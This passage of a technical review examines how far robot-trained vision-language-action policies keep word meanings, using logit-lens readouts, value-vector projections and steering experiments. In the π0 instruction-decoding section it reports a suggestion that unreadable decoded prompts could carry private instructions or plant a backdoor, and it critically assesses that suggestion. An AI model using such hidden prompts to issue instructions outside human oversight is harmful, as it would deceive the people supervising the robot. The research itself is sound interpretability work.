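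Robot scenes may be even harder because they have small objects and unusual camera angles. In *From Intention to Execution* (2025), PaliGemma answered most questions about robot scenes well but made some mistakes. Researchers should therefore first check whether the lens finds the correct word in the base VLM more often than an unrelated word. If it doesn't, the comparison cannot show a loss after robot training.

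Keeping only the patches where the base VLM did well would introduce a different error. Some of those patches scored high by chance, so almost any second model would score lower on them, even if robot training had done no damage. Choosing the object names on one set of frames and measuring them on another avoids this.

### Measures

For a correct word w at one position, five measures are useful:

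```
rank(w)        = 1 + number of tokens that score higher than w
top-k share    = positions where rank(w) ≤ k / positions scored
action share   = action tokens among the top k / k
entropy        = − Σ_v p_v · log2 p_v
margin(w)      = score of w − average score of rival words
```

The rank of w should be computed both over the whole vocabulary and over words only. Its whole-vocabulary rank falls when action tokens overtake it, but its word-only rank falls only when other words do. *Encoded but Unused* supports using ranks rather than raw probabilities. Its rank-based method detected the colour of an object in LLaVA with an AUC of 0.97 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.79 for a method based on the highest probability. Part of that advantage probably came from the rank method also comparing the colour with rival colours and keeping a score for each layer.

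The top-k share is easy to understand but depends on the cutoff. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for facts that language models had inferred but not stated. When the models had adopted a majority's wrong answer, the logit lens rarely ranked the relevant name in the top 100 but still tended to rank it above a control name. A median rank would show this difference. Ni and Zou had planned to use the top 10, found on their development data that this was too strict, and switched to the top 100 before running any tests. A robot study could likewise choose k and the layers on development frames and then keep them fixed.

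The action share follows Häon and colleagues, who counted action tokens among the top 100 tokens for vectors in the weights. The same count works for hidden states, but it needs to be compared with chance. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 256 of which are action tokens, a random set of 100 tokens contains 0.8 action tokens on average.

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across tokens. It can be low whether most of the probability is on "bowl", a comma or an action token, so entropy alone doesn't measure readability.

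*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) used the margin between the correct answer's score and its rivals' scores because a shift common to all the scores cancels out. The margin also excludes action tokens if all the rivals are words. However, the margin shrinks when normalisation scales down the word scores, so it works best alongside the word-only rank.

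### A bowl on a table

In an example with illustrative numbers, a readout after one layer scores ten vocabulary entries for an image patch that covers a bowl. Five entries are the words "bowl", "plate", "the", "cup" and "left", and the policy uses the other five as action tokens. In the base VLM, the words score 4, 2, 2, 1 and 0, and the other five entries score −2 each. After robot training, the action tokens score 6, 6, 5, 5 and 5 in both policy A and policy B. The word scores stay the same in policy A, but the score for "bowl" drops to 0.5 in policy B.

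| Measure | Base VLM | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "bowl" | 74% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Rank of "bowl" among all ten entries | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| "bowl" in the top five | Yes | No | No |
| Action tokens in the top five | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Entropy | 1.33 bits | 2.41 bits | 2.26 bits |
| Rank of "bowl" among the five words | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Margin over "plate" and "cup" | 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 |

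The top five tokens are all action tokens in both policies, so listing them does not distinguish the policies. Entropy is also nearly the same in both, and the probability of "bowl" has collapsed in both, though it is lower in B. The policies differ in how "bowl" compares with other words. In policy A, it still outranks them all by as much as before, but in policy B the lens would not pick it out even if the action tokens were removed.

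This effect can be much stronger with a full vocabulary. If all 256 of OpenVLA's action tokens outscored "bowl", the word could rank no higher than 257th. Its top-100 share would then be zero, even if it outranked every other word at every patch.

### Controls

The simplest control is a word for an object that appears in neither the image nor the instruction. Suppose a bowl covers 20 patches, and "bowl" is among the top five words at 12 of them, while the control word "shoe" is among the top five at one. The net share is 60% − 5% = 55%. Ni and Zou subtract a control name in the same way. To control for the instruction, Jiang and colleagues replaced its noun with either an object outside the scene or another visible object. With the logit lens, the first replacement would show whether a word can appear in the image readouts because of the text alone, and the second would show whether the instruction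 can override what the patch shows.

Shuffling the images tests whether a word appears regardless of what the frame shows. If the target word stays "bowl" but the frame comes from a task with no bowl, the top-k share should fall to the control level. Without this check, a policy trained on many bowl tasks might seem highly readable just because it produces "bowl" at every patch. Scores inside the object's outline should also exceed those outside it. *Encoded but Unused* adds noise to the object's pixels, which should change the readout if it depends on the image. As the noise rose from 0% to 90%, the share of LLaVA's wrong answers for which the method still detected the necessary visual evidence fell from 86.5% to 10.4%.

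Testing on ordinary photographs not used in robot training can help show where a drop in readout quality comes from. A drop only on robot frames suggests a change specific to robot scenes or prompts, while a similar drop on the photographs suggests a broader change in the backbone.

The choice of words also affects the comparison. *Encoded but Unused* takes the best rank among four forms of each word, with and without a capital letter and with and without a leading space. For a bowl, researchers might also accept "dish", but the control word then needs the same number of alternatives, because the best of eight tries will tend to rank higher than the best of four by luck alone. Single-token names are safer than names that split into several tokens. In one of Krojer and colleagues' examples, "belfry" splits into "b", "elf" and "ry", and a high rank for "b" would be very little evidence that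 the hidden state encodes a bell tower.

A fixed word list also misses good descriptions such as "white" or "round". Krojer and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether any of the top five tokens fitted the marked patch, and its judgments agreed substantially with those of humans (Cohen's kappa 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement). In a before-and-after study, the judge's prompt should list the top five words that remain after action tokens are removed, and it should not identify the checkpoint that produced them.

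Image positions with unusually long vectors may need separate treatment. *CircuitProbe* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested positions whose vectors were more than two standard deviations above the average length separately from the object's positions. If robot training changes the number of such positions, an average over the whole image could shift even if the object's patches stay the same.

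Finally, the robot training needs to be repeated with several random seeds. Evaluating one checkpoint on many frames makes its score precise, but doesn't measure how much the score would vary between training runs with the same recipe.

### Varying only the training recipe

A difference between a VLM and one policy may have several causes, even if it is measured perfectly. Hackett and colleagues' two checkpoints are separated by three stages of training. The first taught the backbone action tokens on mixed robot and image-text data, the second trained an action expert with the backbone frozen, and the third trained the whole model on LIBERO robot data. They note that their comparison does not separate the effects of these stages. Saving a checkpoint after each stage would show when the change happened, but the data and the losses would still change together. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025)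 comes closer to separating the causes by fine-tuning OpenVLA with and without an added alignment method, though it compares attention maps instead of word readings.

A matched experiment would start every run from the same VLM and use the same robot examples in the same order, along with the same prompts, attention pattern, learning rate and number of steps. Seven recipes would cover the main predictions:

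| Recipe | Loss on action tokens | Expert's gradients reach the backbone | Image-text data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | No | No | No |
| Action tokens only | Yes | No expert | No |
| Flow matching only | No | Yes | No |
| Joint training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Insulation | Yes | No | No |
| Joint training with co-training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insulation with co-training | Yes | No | Yes |

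Two of these recipes also test the method. Any difference between the frozen backbone and the base VLM comes from an error in the procedure. Insulation without image-text data should closely match the action-token recipe. If those two differ as much as the others, the experiment cannot distinguish the recipes. The last four rows show whether blocking the expert's gradients matters more when the backbone has no text targets.

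Co-training complicates the comparison because image-text examples either replace robot examples or are added to them. Adding them to each batch is better because every policy then trains on the same robot data for the same number of updates, although the co-trained runs use larger batches.

The recipes also learn at different speeds, so after the same number of steps one policy might have readable states only because it has learned less about the task. Saving checkpoints throughout training makes it possible to compare policies both at the same number of steps and at the same success rate on the robot. The experiment needs at least 19 training runs, with three seeds for each of the six recipes that update the backbone and one run with the backbone frozen.

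## Do the weights of a robot-trained backbone still point to words?

Weights are easier to compare before and after robot training than hidden states, because they are the same for every input. Comparing hidden states requires recorded frames, matched prompts and a choice of positions. Häon and colleagues took vectors from the feed-forward layers of a vision-language model and of a policy trained from it, projected them onto the vocabulary, and found words in both. They then amplified vectors that pointed to words like "slow" and measured how the robot's movements changed.

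### How a weight can point to a word

The feed-forward block of a layer adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the hidden state:

```
FFN(x) = Σ_i m_i(x) · v_i
```

Here x is the state entering the block. The v_i are value vectors stored in the layer's weights, and the coefficients m_i set how much of each one the block adds. Only the coefficients depend on the input. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of several VLAs, counts 16,384 value vectors in each layer of PaliGemma's language model, so the model's 18 layers have 294,912 in total.

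A value vector has as many entries as a hidden state, so the unembedding matrix can turn it into one score per token. In the earlier toy example, layer 6 added (6, 0) to the state at a plate patch. Suppose this came from a single value vector, (3, 0), multiplied by a coefficient of 2. The vector's scores are 6 for "plate", 0 for "cup" and −3 for "left", so it points to "plate". At a patch without a plate, the coefficient could be zero, so the vector would add nothing.

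*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) developed this readout for language models. Graduate students searched the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each of ten randomly chosen value vectors per layer for patterns shared by at least four tokens. One vector's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". In GPT-2, 37% of the tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread, so people find some patterns even in noise.

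### PaliGemma and its descendant

Häon and colleagues applied the same rule to PaliGemma and to a policy trained from it, which they call π0. They drew ten value vectors at random from each layer of each model, 180 per model, and counted a vector as patterned if at least four of its top 30 tokens had something in common. They called a pattern non-semantic if a shallow rule explained it, such as words with the same first three letters, and semantic otherwise. Their published examples include these:

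| Model | Layer | Pattern | Some of the top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 3 | None | strick, campa, laun, increa |
| PaliGemma | 6 | Semantic: image websites | pixabay, gettyimages, shutterstock, unsplash |
| PaliGemma | 14 | Semantic: mice and keyboards | mouse, keyboard, keys, clavier |
| Policy | 1 | Non-semantic: action tokens | action tokens 701, 689, 706 and 695 |
| Policy | 14 | None | maneu, shenan, affor, impra |
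| Policy | 15 | Semantic: strong | tough, strength, toughness, strongest |
| Policy | 18 | Semantic: given names | javier, jorge, alberto, felipe |

Patterned vectors were about as common in one model as in the other, and so were semantic vectors. Robot training had therefore not erased the words from the feed-forward weights, even though the policy only had to output actions.

The sample can rule out a collapse in the share of patterned vectors, but not a moderate loss. If about half the vectors are patterned, 180 per model give a 95% margin of roughly 10 percentage points on the difference between the models. For a single layer, with ten vectors from each model, the margin is about 44 points. A larger sample would take a lot of annotation time. Geva and colleagues' annotators averaged 8.5 minutes per vector, and at that pace even these 360 vectors would take 51 hours.

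The researchers themselves also judged which vectors had patterns. They compared the two models with each other but not with random vectors, so it's hard to say how much of either model's rate reflects real structure. A list of action tokens also counts as a pattern, so the overall rate of patterned vectors would stay the same if training turned a "mouse" vector into an action-token vector. The semantic rate would fall, which makes it better evidence than the overall rate.

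A stronger test would compare individual value vectors before and after robot training. Training starts from the VLM's weights, so each value vector in the policy began as the vector at the same place in PaliGemma. Comparing the two would show how many vectors still point to the same words, how many now point to other words and how many now point to action tokens. Independent random samples show only whether the total in each group changed.

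#### Which π0?

The policy Häon and colleagues examined in the comparison was very probably π0-FAST. One of its vectors in the table has only action tokens as its top tokens, and the flow-matching π0 has no vocabulary entries for actions. The vectors in the robot experiments also have action tokens among their top tokens, and the project page labels those demonstrations π0-FAST.

The result is therefore evidence only about a policy whose loss acts on vocabulary scores but whose robot data has no words as targets. It doesn't show what happens to value vectors when the only loss is flow matching, or when the training data also includes captions.

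### Action tokens in every layer

Häon and colleagues next counted how many of each value vector's top 100 tokens were action tokens. In both OpenVLA and the π0 model, the share was at least a few percent in every layer and highest in the last layer. Chance would give 0.8% in OpenVLA. They conclude that VLAs refine their actions from the first layers onward, rather than processing the task in early layers and switching to control in late ones.

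Another possible explanation is that some value vectors already pointed to the action-token entries before any robot training. OpenVLA overwrote rare tokens with its action tokens, and Geva and colleagues found a group of value vectors in the upper layers of their language models that promote rare tokens. Counting the same entries in the base VLM would settle this.

The other explanation applies to the early layers. π0-FAST produces action tokens one at a time and takes the earlier ones as input. PaliGemma uses the same matrix for input and output, so a layer-1 vector that scores highly for action tokens may help represent the latest input token rather than predict the next action.

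The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that robot training rewired "less than 25%" of feed-forward neurons for action prediction. (A neuron here is one value vector together with its coefficient.) The closest measurement in the paper is the share of action tokens among each vector's top 100 tokens, which doesn't show how many neurons were rewired. An average of 25% could mean that every vector has 25 action tokens on its list, or that a quarter of the vectors list only action tokens and the rest list none. The measurement also misses any vector that changed from one word to another. The figure is better read as an upper limit on the average share of action tokens in the lists.

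#### Fine-tuning on DROID

Häon and colleagues also studied the effect of later training by counting how often each token appeared in the value vectors' top lists, both in the base π0-FAST and in a version fine-tuned on real-robot data from DROID. They used a two-proportion z-test to assess the significance of each change. Almost all the most significant changes involved action tokens. These tokens were spread fairly evenly across the base model's lists, but in the fine-tuned model some appeared often and others rarely.

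Word counts changed much less. The 200 most frequent tokens in DROID's instructions appeared on average 1.2 times as often after fine-tuning as before, with a mean z-score of 1.0. Häon and colleagues suggest that reading instructions during robot training may help keep those words in the weights, even though the model never has to output them.

That is plausible, but instead of changing the value vectors, training may have lengthened the unembedding row for a word like "put". This would raise the word's score for every value vector that already had a positive dot product with that row. Projecting both sets of value vectors with the base model's unembedding matrix would rule this out. Counting common words that don't occur in DROID's instructions would also help, because when an action token drops out of a top-100 list, another token takes its place. Both models had already been through robot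 training, so this comparison can't show the effect of turning a VLM into a policy.

### What a layer could add and what it does add

A value vector shows what a layer could add to a hidden state, but what the layer adds on a given input also depends on the coefficients, which the projection leaves out. In the toy example, suppose robot training leaves the "plate" vector (3, 0) unchanged but lowers its coefficient at plate patches from 2 to 0. A survey of the value vectors would show no change, but the state after layer 6 would stay at (1, 1), and the logit lens could no longer distinguish "plate" from "cup".

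There is also a reason to expect unused vectors to keep their words. The gradient for a value vector is

```
gradient for v_i = Σ_positions m_i · g
```

where g is the gradient for the block's output at each position. If a vector's coefficient is close to zero on all the robot data, training barely moves it. The policy's layer 18 still has a vector for "javier", "jorge" and "alberto". It's hard to see what a robot arm would use it for, and the simplest explanation is that robot training seldom activated it. So the similar rates in the two models may partly reflect vectors that play no role in the policy.

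The sign of the coefficient matters as well. In the gated feed-forward blocks of these models, each coefficient is a product of two numbers computed from the input:

```
m_i = GELU(a_i · x) × (b_i · x)
```

Here a_i and b_i are learned weights, and GELU passes large positive numbers and suppresses negative ones. When the second factor is negative, the block subtracts the vector. A vector whose top token is "plate" can therefore lower the score of "plate", and the tokens at the bottom of its list may matter as much as those at the top.

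Finally, the combined output of a feed-forward block can be unreadable even when its individual value vectors are readable. When Geva and colleagues projected the complete output of GPT-2's feed-forward blocks, only 11.8% of the top tokens fitted a pattern other than punctuation or common function words, compared with 36.7% for single value vectors. Testing whether a policy's hidden states still resemble words therefore requires readouts on real inputs.

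Broad labels can also make weights look more organised than they are. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* assigns PaliGemma's value vectors to a handful of robot-related categories. From the first layer to the last, the share labelled as motion verbs rises from 25.8% to 40.3% and the share labelled as gripper state rises from 6.1% to 18.2%, while the share labelled as objects falls from 22.3% to 17.7%. The paper interprets this as a progression from what the model sees to what it should do. But five categories cover 97% of the vectors in the last layer. Häon and colleagues found many vectors with no pattern, so a method that labels nearly all of them is probably choosing the nearest category even when a vector has no clear meaning.

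### Steering with value vectors

If the policy still uses the word meanings in its weights, amplifying the matching value vectors should change what the robot does. To test this, Häon and colleagues picked clusters of value vectors that pointed to a concept and set their coefficients to the same value, usually between 2 and 20, for every input. The rest of the network ran as usual.

They first tried this on OpenVLA in LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated multi-step tasks. They hand-picked clusters of 10 or 20 vectors for "fast" and for "slow", and ran each setting ten times per task. The end of the arm moved an average of 27.73% further per step with the "fast" clusters than with the "slow" ones, and 148.54% further in one setting. All ten matched comparisons were significant at p < 0.001, with effect sizes from −0.091 to 1.419 standard deviations.

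That range is very wide. An effect of 1.4 is large, while the negative value means the difference went slightly the wrong way in at least one comparison. It is also odd that such a small negative effect was significant. If it was measured on paired differences, p < 0.001 would need about 1,300 pairs, but ten tasks with ten runs each give only 100. The tests probably treated individual time steps as independent. Neighbouring steps in a run are very similar, so the p-values overstate the certainty, and the average difference is more useful.

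Häon and colleagues also compared layers by building clusters for "up" from vectors in the first half of OpenVLA's layers, the second half, or all of them. The average displacement along the Y axis was 0.007 with early vectors, 0.086 with late ones and 0.098 with vectors from all layers. Nine of the ten vectors in the all-layer "up" cluster they list come from the second half. One of the ten had an action token in second place, right after "up".

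#### The UR5 robot arm

For the physical tests, Häon and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST on a UR5 robot arm with two small datasets. In one, the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket at low, medium or high height, with 25 episodes at each height. In the other, it carried a toy seal to a plate at low, medium or high speed, with 40 episodes at each speed. The prompts never mentioned height or speed, so the policy saw the variation without labels for it.

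The researchers chose six vectors for each cluster by searching each vector's top ten tokens for keywords, and they set the coefficients to 10. They compared steering against no intervention, against six random vectors, and against adding the keywords to the prompt, as in "low place penguin in basket". They ran each condition ten times.

| Cluster | Keywords | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low | low | Lowest paths of all conditions |
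| High | high | Similar to no intervention |
| Slow | slow, safe | Smallest movements of all conditions |
| Fast | fast, risk | Similar to no intervention |

The random vectors made little difference, and changing the prompt had a weaker effect than steering.

In the speed test, the researchers computed the actions for all conditions at once but executed only those of the unsteered policy, to keep the scenes identical. The "slow" cluster shrank the predicted movements, but because the robot never carried them out, the test doesn't show whether the arm would have finished the task at that speed.

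Häon and colleagues suggest that "high" and "fast" did nothing because the policy already represented its normal movements as high and fast. That isn't obvious, since a third of the demonstrations were low or slow and another third were in between. The contents of the clusters might also explain the result. Several vectors score highly for both a word and its opposite. The top words for one vector in the "low" cluster begin "low", "high", "low", "high", and those for one in the "high" cluster include "low" three times. Half of the vectors in the "slow" cluster are for "safe". If the vectors are numbered layer by layer, 21 of the 24 come from layers 15 to 17, and the three from earlier layers all belong to the two clusters that worked. This may be a coincidence, since early vectors did very little in OpenVLA.

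#### Does the word do the work?

Steering is evidence that some directions in the weights affect movement, but weaker evidence that they do so because of the words they point to. π0-FAST chooses its actions by their scores, and every value vector also has a score for each action token. One vector in the "slow" cluster has four action tokens among its top ten, next to "slow" and "slowly". Amplifying it directly raises the scores of those action tokens, and if they encode small movements, the arm slows down whether or not the policy has any concept of slowness. The "low" cluster is better evidence because its vectors have no action tokens in their top ten. A cleaner test would remove the part of each vector that affects action scores and steer with the rest.

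Forcing a coefficient to 10 shows what effect the vector can have, but not whether the policy relies on it. To test that, researchers would have to set the coefficient to zero during ordinary slow movements and see whether the movements speed up.

Random vectors are the main check on whether any disturbance would have the same effect, and the UR5 tests used the same six random vectors throughout. A follow-up on another robot was less successful. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, fine-tuned π0.5 to approach red or yellow bags of chips, then gave it the neutral instruction "Approach the chips" and amplified six vectors for one of the colours. Over ten runs per condition, the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the prompt worked better than amplifying the vectors, the opposite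 of the UR5 result.

Several things could explain the difference. Jin and colleagues steered towards an object rather than a manner of moving, and π0.5 often ignores the object named in its instructions. Their policy also produced actions with a flow-matching expert, so the value vectors could not directly raise the scores of action tokens. If raising those scores directly explains part of Häon and colleagues' results, steering should be weaker in policies that use a flow-matching expert.

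Strong steering can also break the behaviour it is meant to adjust. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) selected value vectors in OpenVLA by a similar method and measured task success. Without steering, the policy succeeded on 71.37% of attempts at LIBERO tasks. With strong fixed coefficients, success fell to as low as 1.8%, so an arm that moves further per step may simply be failing at its task in a different way. When a trained controller adjusted the coefficients during each run, success was 76.12% while steering speed and 73.88% while steering height, so the vectors can be useful at the right strength.

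Babu and colleagues argue that a link between a value vector and speed doesn't imply control over speed, because the policy's input covers only one moment at a time. This argument seems more convincing for acceleration than for speed, since OpenVLA outputs a displacement at each step and a larger displacement means faster movement.

Choosing vectors by the words they point to may miss the most effective ones. The vectors Babu and colleagues selected were mostly in the second half of the network. In language models, *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trained steering vectors at different depths and found that those in late layers pointed to recognisable words but steered worse. The vectors in early and middle layers steered well, although their vocabulary readouts were nearly as diffuse as those of random directions.

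### Navigation policies

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to robots that follow written directions through a building. It compared the VLM Qwen2.5-VL with DualVLN, a navigation policy built on that VLM. DualVLN's backbone outputs arrow symbols instead of words for directions, though it still outputs "stop". A separate diffusion network produces the movements.

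Their count avoids the sampling problem because it covers all 18,944 value vectors in each layer they examined. They counted the vectors with "forward", "left", "right", "stop" or an arrow among the top 20 tokens. The direction words were as common in DualVLN as in the original VLM. Arrows became more common, especially in the last layers, and so did "stop" in the last layer. The training losses would lead us to expect this pattern, in which symbols the model has to write become more common near the output and words it no longer writes stay as common as before. As with PaliGemma, though, equal totals don't show that the same vectors kept the same words, or that the policy still activates them.

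Makowski and colleagues also steered DualVLN by setting the coefficients for one concept to 10 and those for its opposite to −10. The changes in how often the policy chose each movement were:

| Steering | Forward | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards "forward", away from "turn" | +3.2% | −0.8% | −19.3% |
| Towards "left", away from "right" | +0.8% | −3.0% | +7.8% |

Most of the changes are small, but all go in the intended direction except for a slight rise in forward movement under "left", where it is unclear what change to expect. Suppressing "turn" cut left turns by a fifth but barely changed right turns, which is strange if the vectors represent turning in general. The test covered only five episodes, and the table has no random vectors for comparison. Still, DualVLN never outputs the words "left" or "forward", and a separate network produces its movements. If a larger test with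 random controls reproduced the effect, it would be better evidence than the UR5 results that word-related directions can influence movement without going through the scores of action tokens.

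## What do hidden states decode to before and after robot training?

Reading hidden states, unlike reading value vectors, requires running the model on real images and instructions. Several groups have read the hidden states of ordinary VLMs. For robot policies, the main evidence is one study of π0, which decoded the words of the instruction after each of the first three layers.

### Image positions before robot training

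Ordinary VLMs differ a lot in how readable their image positions are. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* measured its 23.7% in LLaVA on 170 photographs in which the object took up about a sixth of the picture. The same test on 253 photographs with Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller and newer VLM, gave 6.5%. A policy built on a model like Qwen2-VL could therefore have very few readable patches even if robot training removed none.

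Both figures use the best layer for each image, which averaged layer 25.7 of 33 in LLaVA and 25.1 of 29 in Qwen2-VL. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in VLMs that take video. The share of an object's positions that decoded to the right word stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle-to-late layers and then levelled off. Decoding of action words showed the same pattern.

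The layer at which the right word appears also varies between objects and between kinds of words. In the LLaVA example from *Encoded but Unused*, hat and bowl patches gave the right noun from the earliest layers, but "red" and "glass" appeared only later. When the researchers tested each layer separately, evidence of an object's material was already strong in Qwen2.5-VL's early layers, while evidence of its colour and identity rose sharply near the final layer. In LLaVA, the evidence for objects grew more gradually.

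A scorer who accepted only the English name of an object would count some correct readings as misses. For example, in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, patches of a sweater decoded to "swe", and to "diam" and "cross" where the sweater had a diamond pattern. In a photograph of a switch, some patches decoded to the Chinese and Korean words for "year" and "month".

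Token ranks give more information than the top token alone. A forum post, *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, reports that the logit lens ranked the names of objects in the picture at around 11th of LLaVA's 32,000 tokens. Absent objects that the question suggested ranked around 282nd, and other absent objects around 3,142nd. LLaVA's image positions can't attend to a question that follows them, so the gap between the two absent groups probably arises because people ask about objects that suit the scene, such as a lamp in a living room.

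*Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2024) instead scored an object by the highest probability its name received at any image position in any layer. This score also separated present objects from absent ones, and the patches with high scores roughly matched the object's place in the image. But *Encoded but Unused* tested a version of this score on whether a region contained the object, and found an AUC of only 0.53 for LLaVA and 0.58 for Qwen2.5-VL (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.90 and 0.81 for its own rank-based score. The probability score may have done worse because the area outside an object usually has more patches, and so more chances to produce one high probability.

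### Content away from its patch

The word decoded at an image position doesn't always describe the patch there. In a photograph of apples, background patches decoded to numbers that may have been a count of the apples. When the researchers replaced the inputs at such patches with an average vector, LLaVA's description stayed the same and the patches' positions still decoded to the numbers. They suspect the numbers came from the language model's processing and not from those patches.

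Information about an object also extends beyond its outline. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* replaced selected image inputs with an average vector and checked how often LLaVA stopped naming an object it had named before:

| Positions replaced | Average number | Object no longer named |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the object's outline | 12.6 | 33% |
| Outline and immediate neighbours | 33.4 | 72% |
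| Random | 40 | 2% |

LLaVA's image encoder lets every patch attend to every other, so some of this spread happens before the patches reach the language model. The test measures information rather than readable words, but it suggests that a robot study should also score a ring of patches around each object, especially when the objects are small.

In video, content can also carry over from earlier frames. Zhang and colleagues followed the decoded words at one position while a person stood up. Words related to "sitting" persisted after the movement began, then gradually gave way to words related to "standing".

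Esmaeilkhani and Latecki measured how well the lens locates objects by giving each patch a score for the object's name and keeping the patches above a threshold. They compared the result with the object's true outline, using the area of overlap as a percentage of the combined area. On RefCOCO, a set of photographs with descriptions of particular objects, the scores were:

| Model | Original VLM | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a loss on image positions |
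|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.4% | 61.2% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 63.2% | 65.1% | 71.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which has losses only on the answer text, barely improved the maps. The added loss, which trains the model to give "cat" a high probability at patches that show a cat, helped much more. Qwen2.5-VL scored higher than LLaVA here, which is odd because the paper describes the lens as often working poorly on Qwen2.5-VL. But a map depends only on differences between patches, so it can show where the cat is even if "cat" ranks low at every patch.

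Esmaeilkhani and Latecki attribute the weak maps to information moving from image positions to text positions. That explanation is doubtful for the models they tested, because the question can't alter the image states in those models, and attention copies information without deleting the original. A simpler explanation is that training applies no loss at image positions.

Even so, a VLM's language model can often use a word's embedding in place of an object's image patches. Zhang and colleagues took questions that a LLaVA model for video had answered correctly and replaced the object's image inputs with an average vector. Accuracy fell to 17.3%, but it was 82.9% when they used the embedding of the object's name instead.

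### Decoding π0's instruction

Li (2025), in *Task Reconstruction and Extrapolation for π0 using Text Latent*, decoded hidden states from π0 after fine-tuning on LIBERO. The method has four steps:

1. Run the policy on 20 demonstrations of a task and save the hidden state at every instruction position after each layer.
2. Average these states over all time steps of all 20 demonstrations, keeping each layer and each position separate. Li calls the result the task's "text latent".
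3. Take the averaged states from one early layer, compare each with every row of the embedding matrix by cosine similarity, and write down the closest token.
4. Give the resulting string of tokens to the policy as its prompt.

The instruction is the same in every demonstration of a task, so the averaging smooths out what the instruction positions picked up from particular camera images. They can pick this up because instruction and image positions can attend to each other in π0.

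For comparison, Li hid the instruction or replaced each of its tokens with a space. In another condition, Li used a prompt of only spaces but added the averaged states back into the network at every layer. Each figure below comes from 100 runs, ten for each of ten tasks.

| Prompt | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| Instruction hidden | 11% | 14% | 24% |
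| Spaces only | 28% | 16% | 23% |
| Spaces, with averaged states added | 94% | 82% | 81% |
| Tokens decoded from layer 1 | 92% | 66% | 98% |
| Tokens decoded from layer 2 | 73% | 19% | 85% |
| Tokens decoded from layer 3 | 56% | – | 68% |

Adding the averaged states to a blank prompt restored success to at least 81%, so they contain most of what the policy needs from the instruction. The decoded tokens contain less of it, and decoding loses more at deeper layers. On LIBERO-Goal, the layer-2 tokens did no better than spaces, within the margin of error for 100 runs.

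This is a practical case of hidden states containing information that a readout fails to show. But Li added the states from all layers at once, so the 82% on LIBERO-Goal doesn't prove that the layer-2 states alone would have been enough.

#### What the prompts look like

In these examples, □ stands for a token that is invisible or in a script unrelated to the task:

| Instruction | Layer | Decoded prompt |
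|---|---|---|
| put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet | 1 | □ □ wine bottle □ Top QSize □ cabinet |
| push the plate to the front of the stove | 1 | push □ plate QSize □ front QSize □ stove |
| open the middle drawer of the cabinet | 1 | Open □ middle ValueError QSize □ cabinet |
| turn on the stove | 1 | Turn QSize □ stove |
| pick up the milk and place it in the basket | 2 | □ □ □ milk QSize QSize □ □ □ QSize |

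The decoded tokens correspond one for one to the words of the instruction, as in a substitution cipher. "The" always becomes the same invisible character, "of" becomes "QSize", and many nouns stay the same. The substitutions can depend on context, so "drawer" becomes "ValueError" in the third example but "Einf" in an instruction about the top drawer. "QSize" and "ValueError" are names from computer code.

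Li describes most of the prompts as unreadable even to someone who knows the originals, and suggests that people could use them to give a robot private instructions or plant a backdoor. But anyone who knew the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks could probably match "wine bottle Top cabinet" to the right one. The LIBERO-Spatial tasks all involve putting a black bowl on a plate and differ only in where the bowl starts. Several layer-3 prompts keep a word for that place, such as "stove", "cookie" or "table".

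The LIBERO-Object prompts are better candidates for instructions that people can't read. Three of the ten keep no part of the object's name, and in one of those the only surviving word is "basket", which occurs in all ten instructions. The average success rate across the ten prompts was 73%, close to the 70% we would see if the seven that keep part of the name always worked and the other three always failed. Li gives only the average, so it isn't clear whether those three worked at all.

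Strings that people would not recognise as instructions can therefore direct π0, but the surviving words may account for much of the effect. Two further runs would separate the effect of the words from that of the odd tokens. One would keep "wine bottle Top cabinet" and replace the other tokens with spaces, and the other would keep the odd tokens and blank out the words.

#### Why some words survive and others don't

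As expected, some of the instruction's words can still be decoded after the first layers, because the hidden states there still contain those words' embeddings. As long as the layers add little, the nearest embedding will be the original word's.

The odd tokens may come partly from the readout. Li used cosine similarity, which compares only directions, while the logit lens also favours tokens with longer rows in the unembedding matrix. In the earlier toy example, the normalised plate state was (1.4, 0.2) and the row for "plate" was (2, 0). Suppose the vocabulary also has a rare token with the short row (0.7, 0.1):

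| Token | Logit-lens score | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| plate | 2.8 | 0.99 |
| rare token | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The logit lens gives "plate", but the nearest-embedding readout gives the rare token. On real VLMs, Krojer and colleagues found that the nearest-embedding readout gave a fitting description for 32% of image positions, compared with 24% for the logit lens.

Li reports no matching readout of the original PaliGemma, so the odd tokens may not come from robot training. If "the" becomes the same invisible character in PaliGemma too, π0 inherited the substitution. Changes to the embedding matrix are an unlikely cause, since *Bring My Cup!* found that the directions of its rows barely changed in two other π0 policies.

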